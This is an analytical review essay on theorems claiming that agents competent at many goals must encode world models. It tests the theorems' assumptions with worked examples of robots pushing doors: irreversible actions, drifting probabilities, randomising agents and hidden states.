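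Cifuentes raises the same worry about his own extension of the theorem to hidden states. In that setting, a policy that moves at random until it reaches the tested state is already optimal, because it is not penalized for taking longer. He says that adding a time penalty might make the result false.

### Actions that cannot be undone

Cifuentes, Nayebi, and Lu and colleagues all weaken other parts of Theorem 1 but keep the finite, stationary and communicating environment. Nayebi defends the communicating condition by saying that it rules out permanently isolated regions "rather than realistic control problems". That seems too quick, since realistic problems often include actions that can't be undone, such as a robot breaking a glass or a program deleting the only copy of a file.

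The theorem's conclusion fails for a single-use door, whatever goals are chosen. The first push opens the door for good with probability p and otherwise jams it for good. The robot again has its two lamps, and nothing else in this environment is random. For any goal, each branch then has a best success probability of 0, p, 1 − p or 1. The optimal choice depends only on whether p is above or below ½, so the same policy is optimal for p = 0.3 and p = 0.01. For doors with p below ½, no estimate of p based on such a policy can guarantee an error much under 0.25, at any depth.

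If there is a plain door next to the single-use one, however, the experimenter can ask the robot to choose between opening the single-use door and, say, getting at most 6 successes in 20 pushes at the plain one. By varying the two numbers, the experimenter can bring the probability of the second event as close as desired to any value between 0 and 1, and so measure the single-use door's probability to any precision. The usual test gives the plain door's own probability. The tested transition therefore need not be repeatable, as long as the agent can reach a repeatable source of chance before it takes the irreversible step.

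Episodic resets, which return the environment to its start, would also restore repetition. Goyal and Yadav use them this way when states are hidden, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*.

Gradual damage is a milder case. Suppose each push gets the robot in with probability 0.3, breaks the door for good with probability 0.1 and otherwise does nothing. A robot that breaks the door early cannot finish its trials, so the door survives in almost all the sequences that count. The standard test's estimate therefore converges to 0.3/0.9 ≈ 0.333, the chance of getting in given that the door doesn't break. The theorem's bound is false here, but other goals can correct the estimate, for example one that lets the robot choose between breaking the door on its next push and getting in on each of its next two pushes.

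Irreversibility also complicates two broader claims by Richens and colleagues. They suggest that natural agents may have had to solve such tasks without repeated attempts, "perhaps due to risk of death", and so had to learn world models. But death is an irreversible transition, so their theorem doesn't cover environments that contain it. They also expect the demands on agents to be stronger in more realistic environments, such as those with hidden states or non-Markovian dynamics. They may be right about hidden states and non-Markovian dynamics, but irreversibility is also realistic, and at the single-use door it weakens the demand, because an agent can be optimal at every goal while knowing only which outcome is more likely.

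### Infinitely many states

The proof uses finiteness to guarantee that an agent that keeps trying will return to the tested state. Suppose an endless corridor lies behind the door. Whatever the robot does there, it moves one step further in with probability 2/3 and one step back with probability 1/3. It can reach every position from every other, so the environment still counts as communicating. But from the first step of the corridor, its chance of ever getting out is only 1/2.

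Every success now halves the robot's chance of completing the remaining trials, which has the same effect as a discount factor of D = ½. The standard test converges to 0.15/0.85 = 0.176 instead of 0.3. If the corridor's two probabilities were swapped, the robot would always return eventually, and the argument would work as it does in a finite environment. Theorem 1 therefore holds in infinite environments where some policy reaches each state from every other with probability 1.

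Lu and colleagues state a similar condition, requiring a finite sequence of actions that reaches the target with probability 1. Read literally, this would exclude even the plain door, since no finite number of pushes guarantees entry. The wording is probably less precise than they intended.

Continuous states raise a different problem. If a robot's position can be any point on the floor, it may have no chance of returning to exactly the same point. Every policy then has success probability 0 on the goal "return to this exact point and push", and no policy can do better. The theorem is still true in this case but empty, because a bound on the failure rate no longer constrains the agent.

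Dividing the floor into tiles gives a finite set of states. But the chance that a push works may vary within a tile, and the agent can pick the spot that suits the branch it is pursuing. The tested probability is then no longer a single number.

### Probabilities that change

The harm from drift depends on whether the agent can exploit it. Suppose a push works with probability 0.5 on every odd attempt and 0.1 on every even one. The robot cannot avoid the even attempts, because the goal counts every push. The number of successes is no longer binomial, but its median is still within 1 of its mean, so an optimal robot's answers give an estimate close to 0.3. The theorem still holds here in a weaker form, giving the average probability over the trials.

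A door that depends on the time of day is a harder case. Suppose a push works with probability 0.9 by day and 0.1 by night. The robot can tell the time by counting the steps in its history, and it can wait because it has no deadline. It can therefore push only by day to get many successes, or only by night to get few. With 20 trials and k = 10, it can achieve either branch with near certainty.

An optimal robot switches at k = 10, which gives an estimate of 0.5, though the door never has that probability. A robot with a failure rate of 0.01 can switch anywhere from 6 to 14, so its estimate can be anywhere from 0.30 to 0.70. More trials widen this range until it covers nearly everything between 0.1 and 0.9. The error bound therefore fails even for a robot that is close to optimal.

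If the pattern repeats, adding the hour to the state solves the problem. The two-state door becomes an environment with 48 states and fixed probabilities, and Theorem 1 then recovers the daytime and night-time values separately. A trend that never repeats is harder to handle, because adding the date to the state would make the state space infinite, and the robot could never revisit a state. Each push would then be like a push on a single-use door, which an experimenter could measure only by comparing it with some other source of chance that stays the same.

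The robot in this example also knows the timetable in advance. An agent that met an unfamiliar door would have to estimate the current probability from its own recent pushes, a case Theorem 1 does not cover. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) studies agents that face a family of environments and are not told which they are in. Such an agent sees only its own trajectory, so whatever it knows about the present environment has to be in its memory.

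## Agents that act at random or succeed only on some goals

Theorem 1 covers agents that never randomise and come close to the best possible success rate on every goal up to a given depth. Few trained agents meet either condition. PPO, a widely used algorithm for training agents by trial and error, produces policies that assign probabilities to actions, and even strong agents fail outright at some tasks. Several results from 2026 relax these conditions, but the recovered model is less accurate or covers less of the environment.

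### Random choices

Suppose the robot at the plain door, where a push works with probability p = 0.3, tosses a fair coin to choose between the low branch ("at most k successes in N pushes") and the high branch ("more than k"). It then carries out the chosen branch perfectly. Any N pushes satisfy exactly one branch, so the robot succeeds half the time, whatever k and p are. No policy can do better than always succeeding, so the robot's failure rate on these goals is at most ½. It would behave the same way at any other door, so its choices carry no information about this one.

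Cifuentes proves that randomising agents do reveal the transition probabilities if their failure rate δ stays below ½. His Theorem 2 assumes this for all goals of depth 2N + 1. Writing L for the natural logarithm of 2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ), he shows that the policy fixes an estimate p̂ with

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p)L / N ) + 2L/(3N) + 1/N.

The goals are the same as in Theorem 1, but the experimenter now looks at which branch the agent *favours*, meaning chooses with higher probability. The estimate is k/N, where k is the largest value at which the agent does not favour the low branch.

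To see where the ½ comes from, suppose the better branch succeeds with probability ½ + ε. An agent that gives each branch half its probability succeeds with probability ½, so its failure rate is 2ε/(1 + 2ε). An agent whose failure rate δ is lower than this must favour the better branch, which means it must do so once ε exceeds δ/(2(1 − δ)). With δ = 0.1, this happens when the better branch succeeds more than 55.6% of the time. With δ = 0.45 the threshold is 90.9%, and with δ = ½ it reaches 100%, so the agent never has to favour either branch. The rest of the proof limits how far from the mean Np a value of k can lie if the agent does not have to favour the better branch there.

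For the door with 50 pushes, the second and third columns of the table list the values of k at which the agent could choose or favour the worse branch.

| δ | Deterministic agent | Randomising agent | Theorem 1 bound | Bound for randomising agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none | 0.065 | 0.106 |
| 0.1 | none | 14 | 0.068 | 0.113 |
| 0.3 | 14 and 15 | 13 to 16 | 0.077 | 0.139 |
| 0.45 | 14 and 15 | 11 to 18 | 0.087 | 0.194 |

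Some of the difference between the bounds comes from the proof rather than from randomness. In the first row, the agent is optimal, so it must always choose the better branch unless the two are tied. Being allowed to randomise gives it no extra freedom, yet its bound rises from 0.065 to 0.106. At higher failure rates, randomising does make the estimate less precise. With δ = 0.45, a randomising agent's answers can put the estimate anywhere from 0.20 to 0.36, whereas a deterministic agent's can only put it between 0.28 and 0.32.

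Cifuentes finds the weaker bound natural because randomised methods often require less understanding. His example is primality testing, where the randomised Miller–Rabin test relies on well-known facts about modular arithmetic, while the deterministic AKS algorithm relies on deeper results about polynomials. The comparison is only partly apt, because randomising makes primality testing easier but doesn't help a robot that sees the state. The robot would do at least as well by always choosing the better branch.

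Cifuentes attributes the limit of ½ to the either-or form of the goals. A longer goal could probably avoid it. Suppose the robot had to answer the same question ten times in a row, with a new opening action and a new set of pushes each time. Its success relative to the best possible would be the product of ten ratios, one for each round. If its failure rate on the whole goal were 0.9, the product would be at least 0.1, so the ratio would be at least 0.79 in at least one round. The failure rate in that round would be at most 0.21, which is below ½. He does not prove this, and an experimenter would still have to work out which rounds to trust.

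An experimenter who can only watch a randomising agent act also has to repeat each question to find out which branch the agent favours, whereas a deterministic agent's choice is clear after one trial. Telling a 55% preference from an even split takes around 400 repetitions, each starting from the same history.

### Success on average

If an agent always fails at even one goal, its worst-case failure rate is 1 and Theorem 1 guarantees nothing. Nayebi replaces the worst case with an average and also allows agents that randomise.

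His argument starts from a lemma about a single choice. If an agent picks the worse of two options with probability w, its failure rate is

δ = w × (better − worse) / better,

where "better" and "worse" are the success probabilities of the two options. So a mistake costs little when the options are nearly equal and a lot when they are far apart. With 50 pushes and k = 14, the branches succeed with probabilities 0.447 and 0.553, and a robot that chooses the wrong one half the time has a failure rate of only 0.10. At k = 20 the probabilities are 0.952 and 0.048, and the same carelessness gives a failure rate of 0.47.

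Nayebi also changes how the experimenter computes the estimate. Theorem 1 uses the first switch from the high branch to the low one, so one wrong answer can change the estimate a lot. He instead adds up the agent's probabilities of choosing the high branch over all values of k from 0 to N, subtracts ½ and divides by N. One wrong answer then changes the estimate by at most 1/N.

For his Theorem 1, he averages the agent's failure rate over every transition and every k, and assumes that this average is at most δ̄. The average error of the recovered model is then at most

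2t × (average of √(p(1 − p)/N)) + δ̄/c + a term of order 1/N,

where c = 4γ/(1 + 2γ), t = √((1 + 2γ)/(1 − 2γ)), and γ is any number between 0 and ½.

For values of k where both branches succeed with probabilities within γ of ½, the proof allows the agent to choose wrongly every time. Chebyshev's inequality shows there are at most about 2t√(Np(1 − p)) such values, which gives the first term. For all other values of k, the lemma limits the probability of a wrong choice to the failure rate divided by c, which gives the second term. A larger γ puts more values of k in the first group but tightens the limit on the rest.

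The proof also works for individual transitions. For the push at the door, with an average failure rate δ̄ of 0.1 and the best choice of γ, it gives a bound of about 0.44 with 50 pushes, 0.19 with 1,000 and 0.14 with 10,000. The bound of 0.44 is almost useless, since a guess of ½ is never wrong by more than ½. The second term always exceeds δ̄, because c is less than 1, so the bound stays above 0.1 however long the tests are.

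This floor arises because an agent can have a low average failure rate and still fail almost completely on some questions. A robot might be certain that a push works with probability 0.4 but otherwise act perfectly. In very long tests, it chooses wrongly on the 10% of questions where k/N is between 0.3 and 0.4, and it fails almost completely on each of them. Its average failure rate is therefore about 0.1, and so is the error in its model. Theorem 1 would not cover this robot, because its worst-case failure rate is close to 1.

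The condition is also very easy to meet in large environments. With 20 states, the average transition probability is 0.05, because the probabilities of the possible next states add up to 1. An agent that knew nothing and always chose the low branch would be wrong only when k was below the median, which is about 5% of the questions, so its average failure rate would be at most about 0.05. The model recovered from it would put every probability at 0, with an average error of exactly 0.05. An experimenter therefore learns nothing about such an environment from a guarantee weaker than that. Nayebi's theorems on hidden states exclude constant policies like this one by requiring enough confident bets on both sides, but his Theorem 1 does not.

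Richens and colleagues had already tested agents that fail completely on some goals. They trained agents on random exploration of a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, and repeated the training ten times. On some goals the agents' failure rate was 1, so Theorem 1 gave no guarantee. The average error of the recovered model still fell roughly as 1/√n, where n was the greatest depth at which the agents kept their *average* failure rate below a fixed low level. Complete failure on a few goals therefore does not necessarily make the recovered model inaccurate. But these were the agents that planned with explicit models, so longer training improved both their competence and the accuracy of the recovered probabilities.

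Nayebi also shows that the recovered model's transition probabilities are not enough, in general, to answer counterfactual questions about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. If choosing an action counts as an intervention, they are enough to answer questions such as "what would happen if I pushed now?". His proof compares two systems, which can be pictured as machines with a button, a light and a hidden fair coin. In the first machine, the light comes on if the coin lands heads, and the button does nothing. In the second, pressing the button reverses the effect of the coin. In both machines, the light comes on half the time, whether or not anyone presses the button. But if the light came on when nobody pressed the button, pressing it would have left the light on in the first machine and off in the second. Even an agent that is perfect on every diagnostic goal need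 not know which machine it is facing.

### Success on one transition at a time

An average can hide the failures that matter most. If a robot must unlock a door before it can do anything else, knowing the rooms beyond will not make up for being wrong about the lock. Lu and colleagues call such steps bottlenecks and certify an agent's knowledge of one transition at a time.

Lu and colleagues' impossibility result for repeated goals covers only imperfect deterministic agents that ignore their history. They still take it as a reason to treat agents as specialists, competent in some parts of an environment and unreliable in others.

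For each transition, Lu and colleagues consider only goals whose best achievable success probability depends on that transition alone. The proof of Theorem 1 was already local in this sense. It bounds the error for each transition using only the failure rate on that transition's own tests, so the bound holds even if the agent does very badly on all the others. Lu and colleagues add their exact-count test (k successes or k + 1) and a procedure for deciding which transitions to trust.

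The error bound for that test includes the term δp(1 − p)/(1 − 2δ), which does not shrink as the number of trials grows. For the door with δ = 0.1, this term is 0.026. The Theorem 1 bound starts out larger but falls towards zero, and it becomes tighter at about 290 pushes. (Using the same n in both published formulas gives about 630 instead, but this confuses trials with depth.) The new test is therefore most useful for agents that are very reliable on goals of moderate length.

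The certification procedure goes through the values of k in order and turns each choice into an inequality for p. With 20 pushes, an optimal robot prefers exactly six successes to exactly five and to exactly seven. If its failure rate is at most 0.1, the first preference implies that p is at least 0.265 and the second that it is at most 0.357. If the procedure then finds that the *true* p lies in this interval, the transition passes, and the estimate is 6.5/21 = 0.31.

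Running the procedure thus requires already knowing the true probability, so it can certify an agent's model but not discover one. Lu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest taking the probability from a simulator, logged data or targeted measurements. They describe the result as an audit, which could identify the parts of a known environment that a black-box agent understands well enough for long plans to rely on them. Once a transition has passed, the estimate itself comes from the agent's choices alone.

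The word "certified" also overstates what the audit covers, since it checks only the agent's first action for each goal. A robot that chose each first action correctly and then stood still would pass the audit but fail at every goal.

In their main experiment, Lu and colleagues trained ten agents on random walks of 4,000 steps in a grid world with 20 states and 5 actions. Each agent planned with an explicit model built from its own walk and treated all outcomes of any untried action as equally likely. The experimenters tested 100 randomly chosen transitions with probabilities between 0.05 and 0.95, which keeps near-zero probabilities from dominating the averages. The percentage that passed depended strongly on how strict the filter was.

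| δ used in the filter | 25 trials | 100 trials | 400 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 26.0% | 7.3% | 3.2% |
| 0.05 | 35.7% | 18.0% | 13.0% |
| 0.15 | 53.5% | 40.2% | 35.0% |

The average error fell with more trials among the transitions that passed the filter, but stayed high among the others. Much of this follows from the design, because the filter discards transitions where the agent's choices disagree with the true probability, and longer tests detect smaller disagreements. The falling error therefore reflects stricter selection and is not evidence that the agents understood more.

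A second set of results, from an environment with 100 states based on Atari video games, does not fit this pattern. With the filter at δ = 0.01, the mean error rose from 0.028 with 10 trials to 0.053 with 100. It was also higher under strict filters than under lenient ones, the reverse of the grid-world result. For 100 trials and δ = 0.01, the theorem limits the error to 0.0076 for any transition that passes the filter, whatever the value of p. Lu and colleagues write that these results support their main claims but do not explain the discrepancy. Perhaps the mean included transitions that had failed the filter.

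They also ran a case study in a maze with 625 states, where an agent built its model from 30,000 random steps and planned the shortest path through it. When they placed a key and a door at transitions that had passed the filter, the agent fetched the key and reached the door by a nearly optimal route. When they placed a pen and paper at transitions that had failed, it ran into walls and got stuck in loops. This is the expected behavior of a planner with an accurate map of one region and a poor map of another. The result shows that the filter can tell the two regions apart, though only for an agent known to plan from a map.

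What about an observer who doesn't have the true probabilities? Such an observer might look for an environment in which the agent's behaviour would make sense, and take that as the agent's model. Lu and colleagues show that this can go wrong. Suppose the agent's real failure rate on some goals of depth n is more than γ, but the observer assumes that it is at most a smaller number δ. Then the observer's environment must misstate the outcome probabilities of some action by more than

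(γ − δ)V / ((2 − δ)n),

where V is the best achievable success probability. With γ = 0.5, δ = 0.1, V = 1 and n = 100, that is only 0.002, so the error the result guarantees is small. The proof also follows the agent for just n steps, so it does not cover goals that the agent may take any amount of time to reach.

### Success at one task

The results so far all require an agent that accepts many goals, but many trained agents pursue only one reward. In the plain door example, a policy for one reward provides at most two bits of information about the environment. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, an optimal policy provides exactly this maximum.

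They consider an observer who knows the reward but nothing about the environment except that it has n states and m actions. (Here n is no longer a depth.) The observer treats all possible sets of transition probabilities as equally likely and then learns which policy is optimal. The *mutual information* between environment and policy measures how much this reduces the observer's uncertainty, on average. Harwood and colleagues show that it equals n log m bits, with the logarithm taken to base 2. This holds for every reward that depends only on the state and is not the same in all states. The agent may maximise its total reward over a fixed number of steps, its discounted total or its long-run average. (For a single step, the starting position must have some chance of being any of the states.)

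The proof first shows that the environments in which two policies do equally well make up a vanishingly small share of all environments, so ties can be ignored. It then uses a symmetry between the actions. In any environment with the door's two states and two actions where the best policy is to push from outside and go back from inside, exchanging the effects of the two actions on the outside makes it best to go back from both sides. This exchange pairs each environment of the first kind with one of the second, so the two policies are optimal in equally many environments. The same argument works for any two policies. Since there are mⁿ policies, the observer learns which of mⁿ equally large groups the environment belongs to, which is worth log mⁿ = n log m bits.

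In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, one optimal policy supplies about 46 bits. The environment has 1,900 free transition parameters, because each of the 100 state-action pairs has 20 possible next states whose probabilities add up to 1. Recording each parameter to about three decimal places takes ten bits, or 19,000 bits in all. One optimal policy supplies about 0.25% of that. Even if the policy for each new reward gave entirely new information, an observer would need optimal policies for at least 410 different rewards to reach this precision.

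The 46 bits identify only the best action in each state, given what the agent will do afterwards. They don't specify how much better that action is or how likely any outcome is. Similarly, Richens and colleagues found that the choices of agents that look only one step ahead rank the actions without determining any probability.

Harwood and colleagues call their figure a "precise information-theoretic lower bound" on the implicit world model that optimality requires. That description depends on what the observer already expects. They extend the result to observers with other expectations, provided those observers treat the names of the actions as interchangeable. But most observers know something about what actions do. Suppose an observer knows everything about the plain door except p, knows that p is above zero, and sees a robot with a reward for being inside. The optimal policy is to push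 from either side, whatever p is, so learning the policy gives the observer no information. A table with n entries and m options for each can't carry more than n log m bits, so for observers with prior knowledge the figure is an upper bound.

The agents in this result have no memory, never randomise, see the full state and act exactly optimally. Harwood and colleagues list near-optimal policies as an open problem. If two actions lead to almost the same outcomes, a near-optimal agent may take either one, so an observer can learn little about the environment from its choice.

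## Hidden states, with goals stated about those states

Every agent so far could see the state of its environment. In his Theorem 3, Cifuentes drops that assumption and still recovers the transition probabilities, with the same error bound as in his theorem on randomising agents. The agent now has only its observations, but its goals still refer to the true states, so a robot may have to "push from outside and get in" even if it cannot tell outside from inside.

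Cifuentes himself calls the result "somewhat counterintuitive", because it covers environments like the blind door, where every observation is the same.

### Moving at random

In the proof of Theorem 1, the agent follows a planned route back to the tested state after each trial. An agent that cannot see where it is cannot follow such a route, so Cifuentes has it return by chance instead. The agent's first action labels the branch, as before. After that, it ignores its observations and picks each action uniformly at random.

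This agent still gets to make its trials because, as with the planned route, every attempt has at least some fixed chance of success. A random agent will sometimes pick the right actions. At the blind door, "go back, push" always ends with a push from outside, and the robot picks that sequence with probability 1/4 on any two consecutive actions. The chance of taking 40 actions without a push from outside is therefore at most (3/4)²⁰, or about 0.003, and it falls towards zero as the number of actions grows.

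The trials also succeed as often as before. Because the agent's actions do not depend on its observations, the observations drop out of the calculation. The probability of a run of states and actions is the product, over its steps, of

P(s′ | s, a) / |A|,

where |A| is the number of actions. Cifuentes then argues by induction on the list of required outcomes, such as "in, not in, not in". The robot wanders until its first push from outside, which happens with probability 1, and that push works with probability p. The rest of the list is shorter, so the induction already supplies its probability, whatever state the robot has landed in. A list of N outcomes with r successes therefore has probability p^r (1 − p)^(N − r), exactly what the best sighted agent achieves.

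An agent that cannot see the state can do no better than that, though Cifuentes does not spell out this step. A sighted agent could ignore the state, generate imitation observations with the right probabilities, and act as the other agent would. The best success probabilities on the two branches are therefore still P(X ≤ k) and P(X > k), and the rest of the proof holds unchanged. With 20 pushes at the blind door, an optimal robot switches to the low branch at k = 6, just as at the plain door, and the estimate of p is again 0.30. The goals of width 2 also carry over, because they consist of the same kind of lists.

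### Chance or memory

Cifuentes gives a small example of why the planned route had to be abandoned. The environment is deterministic, with three states and two actions. One action leads from the first state to the second, and the other leads from the second to the third, but the first two states produce the same observation. A deterministic agent that reacts only to its current observation must take the same action in both, so it never reaches the third state. An agent that picks its actions at random reaches it with probability 1.

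Memory would also solve the problem. An agent that remembers whether it has already moved can take the two actions in order and arrive in two steps. *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2023) makes the same point about another small POMDP, where an optimal policy for reaching the target needs "either finite-memory or randomization". It is less clear how often memoryless agents benefit from randomising in practice. *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs* (2025) cites reports of a benefit, along with experiments from 2023 that cast doubt on how general it is.

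In some problems, the exact probabilities with which a policy chooses its actions matter. *Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs* (2024) gives an example with three states that all look alike and a reward at every step, where the best memoryless policy takes one of its two actions with probability about 0.39. For Cifuentes's diagnostic goals, any probabilities work equally well as long as none is zero, because the robot isn't penalized for being slow.

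At the blind door, the robot starts outside and the goal is the low branch with 20 pushes and k = 6. The options compare as follows.

| What the robot does after its first action | Chance of success | Average number of actions | Can it tell whether it succeeded? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the state, pushes when outside, goes back when inside | 0.608 | about 26 | yes |
| Blind, alternates between going back and pushing | 0.608 | about 40 | no |
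| Blind, moves at random | 0.608 | about 51 | no |
| Blind, always pushes | 0.001 | rarely finishes | no |

The robot that always pushes fails because once it gets in, it stays in, and its later pushes no longer count as trials.

The alternating robot needs no randomness, and more generally, a deterministic agent can be optimal on the diagnostic goals because it can repeat a fixed list of actions that is long enough to offer some chance of a trial from every state. If such an agent's first observation is always the same, its first action commits it to one branch, and the original bound of Theorem 1 applies for any failure rate below 1. Cifuentes states his theorem only for failure rates below ½, the limit he needs for agents that randomise. If the first observation is noisy, even a deterministic agent may choose differently from one attempt to the next, so ½ is the safe limit there too.

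### Achieving a goal without knowing it

When the state is hidden, an agent can achieve a goal without knowing that it has. Cifuentes illustrates this with a robot on a line of five positions. It can move left or right, and stepping off either end puts it back in the middle. Its sensor usually reports the true position, but with probability p_F it reports only "fail". The goal is to reach one of the ends and be in the middle at the next step. If the sensor fails just as the robot lands in the middle, the robot has achieved its goal but has not seen that it did.

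(Cifuentes considers a policy that moves left unless the sensor fails and right when it does. The success probability he prints for it leaves out the chance of reaching each end first. If moves always worked and the sensor failed one time in ten, his formula would give 1, but the correct value is about 0.89.)

The robot on the line can usually find out later whether it succeeded, because its sensor will work again, but the robot at the blind door never can. When it chooses the low branch with k = 6, its chance of success is 0.608. After all 20 pushes, its belief that it succeeded is still 0.608, however long it waits. The alternating robot knows exactly how many trials it has made but can't tell how any of them turned out. The theorem measures the robot's competence from the point of view of an observer who can see the door and so knows whether the robot succeeded.

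The blind door also shows a problem with the premise of Theorem 3. Cifuentes defines a near-optimal agent as one that, for every goal and every starting state, comes close to the best policy *for that starting state*. An agent that sees where it starts can do this. But suppose the goal is "push now if you are outside, or go back now if you are inside". For either starting state some policy succeeds with certainty, but a blind robot has to push with the same probability q in both cases. It succeeds with probability q from outside and 1 − q from inside, so its failure rate is at least ½ from one of the two. Theorem 3 requires a failure rate below ½, so, read literally, it applies to no robot at the blind door.

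An easy repair is to assume only that the agent is competent at the diagnostic goals. This is enough because Cifuentes fixes a single initial state before he states his theorems, his proof uses only the diagnostic goals, and on those goals one blind policy is optimal from both sides of the door.

### Arithmetic about the door

Cifuentes remarks that the optimal policy in his theorem moves "mostly at random" and does all of its reasoning at the first step. The diagnostic goals depend on the environment only through the one probability being tested. The agent only has to work out which of two events is more likely when it moves at random.

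This makes the theorem a weak guide to skill under uncertainty. Such skill matters at the latch door, where a push works with probability 0.8 if the hidden latch is sound and 0.2 if it is worn. Suppose the robot has just serviced the latch, which is now equally likely to be sound or worn. Its goal is to push once from outside, whatever the result, and then to get in on its next push from outside. If the first push works, the latch is probably sound and the robot should leave it alone, so the next push will work with probability 0.68. If the first push fails, the robot should service the latch again, so the next push will work with probability 0.5. With this strategy, the robot succeeds with probability 0.59 overall. A robot that ignored the result of the first push would succeed with probability 0.5, and one that could see the latch would succeed with probability 0.8.

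Seeing more and remembering more both improve the chance of success on this goal. On the diagnostic goals, neither helps once the first action is right, which is why Cifuentes can calculate the best success probabilities. For POMDPs in general, according to *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, computing an optimal policy is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can do it in every case.

But the same complaint applies to Theorem 1. When the state is visible, moving randomly works as well on the diagnostic goals as following a planned route, so that theorem doesn't test the agent's ability to find its way either. In both cases, the evidence for a world model comes from the first actions. A robot needs p to do the arithmetic, and this holds for every transition, including those along routes it never had to plan.

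Random movement is good enough only because the goals have no deadline, which is the subject of Cifuentes's third remark. At the blind door it only doubles the number of actions, but elsewhere the increase can be enormous. For example, suppose a lock has two keys and a code of 20 presses, and any wrong press returns it to the start. An agent that knows the code opens the lock in 20 presses, while one pressing at random needs about two million on average. With a time penalty, the best success probability would also depend on how much the agent can see along the way.

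### Where the knowledge could come from

A robot at the blind door could not have discovered p by itself. It sees the same thing at a door where pushes work three times in ten as at one where they work seven times in ten, so if it relies only on its observations, it must behave the same way at both. Suppose it has to choose between "at most nine of 20 pushes work" and "ten or more work". The low branch succeeds with probability 0.952 at the first door, and the high branch succeeds with probability 0.983 at the second. A deterministic robot picks the wrong branch at one of the doors and has a failure rate of at least 0.95 there. By randomising, it can reduce its worse failure rate to 0.48. With longer tests that figure rises towards ½, which is where Theorem 3 stops applying. So a blind robot that meets the theorem's premise on long tests, for whichever door it is given, must have information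 that did not come through its sensors.

The robot could learn p from a trainer who can see the door. If the trainer rewards the robot every time it achieves "push from outside and get in", the robot can tell from the reward whether each push worked, and after 100 attempts it can estimate p with a standard error of about 0.05. The rewards give it information about the door during training that it doesn't have when it acts. Engineers often train robots this way in simulators, where the program that computes the reward has access to the full state and the robot's policy gets only camera images. Someone could also tell the robot what p is.

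Like Theorem 1, Theorem 3 assumes nothing about training. Its goals already refer to the hidden workings of the environment, and whoever judges success has to be able to check those workings. The theorem therefore does not show that an agent must *discover* them in order to act well on what it sees.

### What the theorem settles about hidden variables

Richens and colleagues asked what an agent would need to learn about hidden variables to be as flexible as one that sees everything. If "as flexible" means competent at the same goals, including those about the hidden variables, Cifuentes has shown that the agent's policy must contain the same transition probabilities. In the latch door example, these are the 0.8 and the 0.2 themselves. The experimenter gives goals about pushes "from outside with a sound latch", and only pushes made in that condition count as trials, even though the robot doesn't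 know which ones they are.

Nayebi fairly describes this as recovery "under fully observed goals". He also argues that hidden states prevent us from inferring transition probabilities directly from an agent's choices, because the success probability of a diagnostic branch becomes a mixture over the states the agent might be in. This is compatible with Theorem 3 because the two results concern different goals. If the goal is only "push from outside", the chance that a push works is an average of 0.8 and 0.2 that depends on the history. Adding "with a sound latch" removes the mixture, but an experimenter can add those words only if goals may refer to what the agent cannot see.

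Cifuentes concedes in his second remark that if goals referred to observations, an optimal agent at a place like the blind door would not need to know the underlying probabilities. He leaves open which transitions could still be recovered. Goyal and Yadav instead target the dynamics of the observations.

Goals about hidden states also require the agent to know which states the words refer to. Suppose a second latch door has the names swapped, so that pushes work with probability 0.2 when the latch is "sound" and 0.8 when it is "worn". Servicing produces either condition equally often, so the two doors generate the same observations with the same probabilities. A robot could learn from long experience that there are two kinds of latch, and that pushes work four times as often on one as on the other. It could not learn from its observations which kind the experimenter calls sound, yet Theorem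 3 requires opposite choices at the two doors.

The recovered model also lacks the probabilities that link states to observations, which an agent with hidden states needs. A random mover ignores its sensor, so the diagnostic goals have the same best success probabilities whether the sensor is perfect or useless. For the robot on the line, an experimenter can use these goals to learn how often a move works but not how often the sensor fails. The experimenter might estimate the sensor's failure rate by making the robot choose between a task that depends on the sensor and a run of successes with a known probability, but would first have to know how the best possible success rate on that task varies with p_F. Without the sensor's failure rate, the robot cannot update its belief correctly, so it could answer every diagnostic question perfectly and still misjudge where it is.

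## Hidden states, with goals stated about observations

Someone who sees only what the robot sees cannot check whether it has pushed "with a sound latch". Goals avoid this problem if they mention only actions and observations, such as "push from outside and see the inside at the next step", but Cifuentes's theorem on hidden states then no longer applies. Some of the probabilities in that theorem cannot be recovered from such goals, because environments with different hidden workings can produce exactly the same observations.

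### Doors that look alike

Suppose the latch door has a *restless latch*, which becomes sound or worn with equal probability at the start and again after every action. As before, a push from outside works with probability 0.8 if the latch is sound at that moment and 0.2 if it is worn. A second door is identical except that these probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. At both doors the robot's belief in a sound latch is always 0.5, whatever it has seen, so its next push works with probability

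0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5.

So at either door, every push is a fair coin toss, independent of earlier pushes. Renaming the two kinds of latch would not turn one door into the other, because the doors have different hidden probabilities.

The hidden probabilities therefore cannot be recovered from the policy. If two environments give every sequence of observations the same probability under every sequence of actions, any policy has the same chance of success in both on every goal about observations, however long. A policy that is optimal at one door is therefore optimal at the other, and a procedure that computes the hidden probabilities from that policy must return the same answer for both. The two probabilities could be any pair with an average of 0.5. Even the larger one alone could be anything from 0.5 to 1, so no estimate of it can guarantee an error below 0.25.

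Statisticians know this as the equivalence problem for hidden Markov models, which are partially observable processes without actions. *Hidden Markov Model Identifiability via Tensors* (2013) defines two models as equivalent if they give every sequence of observations, of any length, the same probability. According to *Local Equivalence Problem in Hidden Markov Model* (2018), Ito, Amari and Kobayashi solved the problem of deciding when two models are equivalent.

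The same limit holds when there are actions. *Toward Learning POMDPs Beyond Full-Rank Actions and State Observability* (Shaw, Manderson and colleagues, 2026) aims to let robots work out hidden mechanisms, such as locks, by trying them. Its method groups states that produce the same observations and learns the transitions between groups. To show that no method could do better from such data, the paper constructs two environments that match on all observations but have different transitions within a group.

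How much is lost depends on the environment. At the original latch door, the latch doesn't change until the robot services it, so the result of one push is evidence about the next. After a service, a push works with probability 0.5, and two pushes in a row both work with probability (0.8² + 0.2²)/2 = 0.34. Someone who knows that there are two equally likely kinds of latch can work out the two success probabilities from these figures, because 0.8 and 0.2 are the only two numbers with an average of 0.5 and an average square of 0.34. The only thing they can't determine from the observations is which kind to call "sound".

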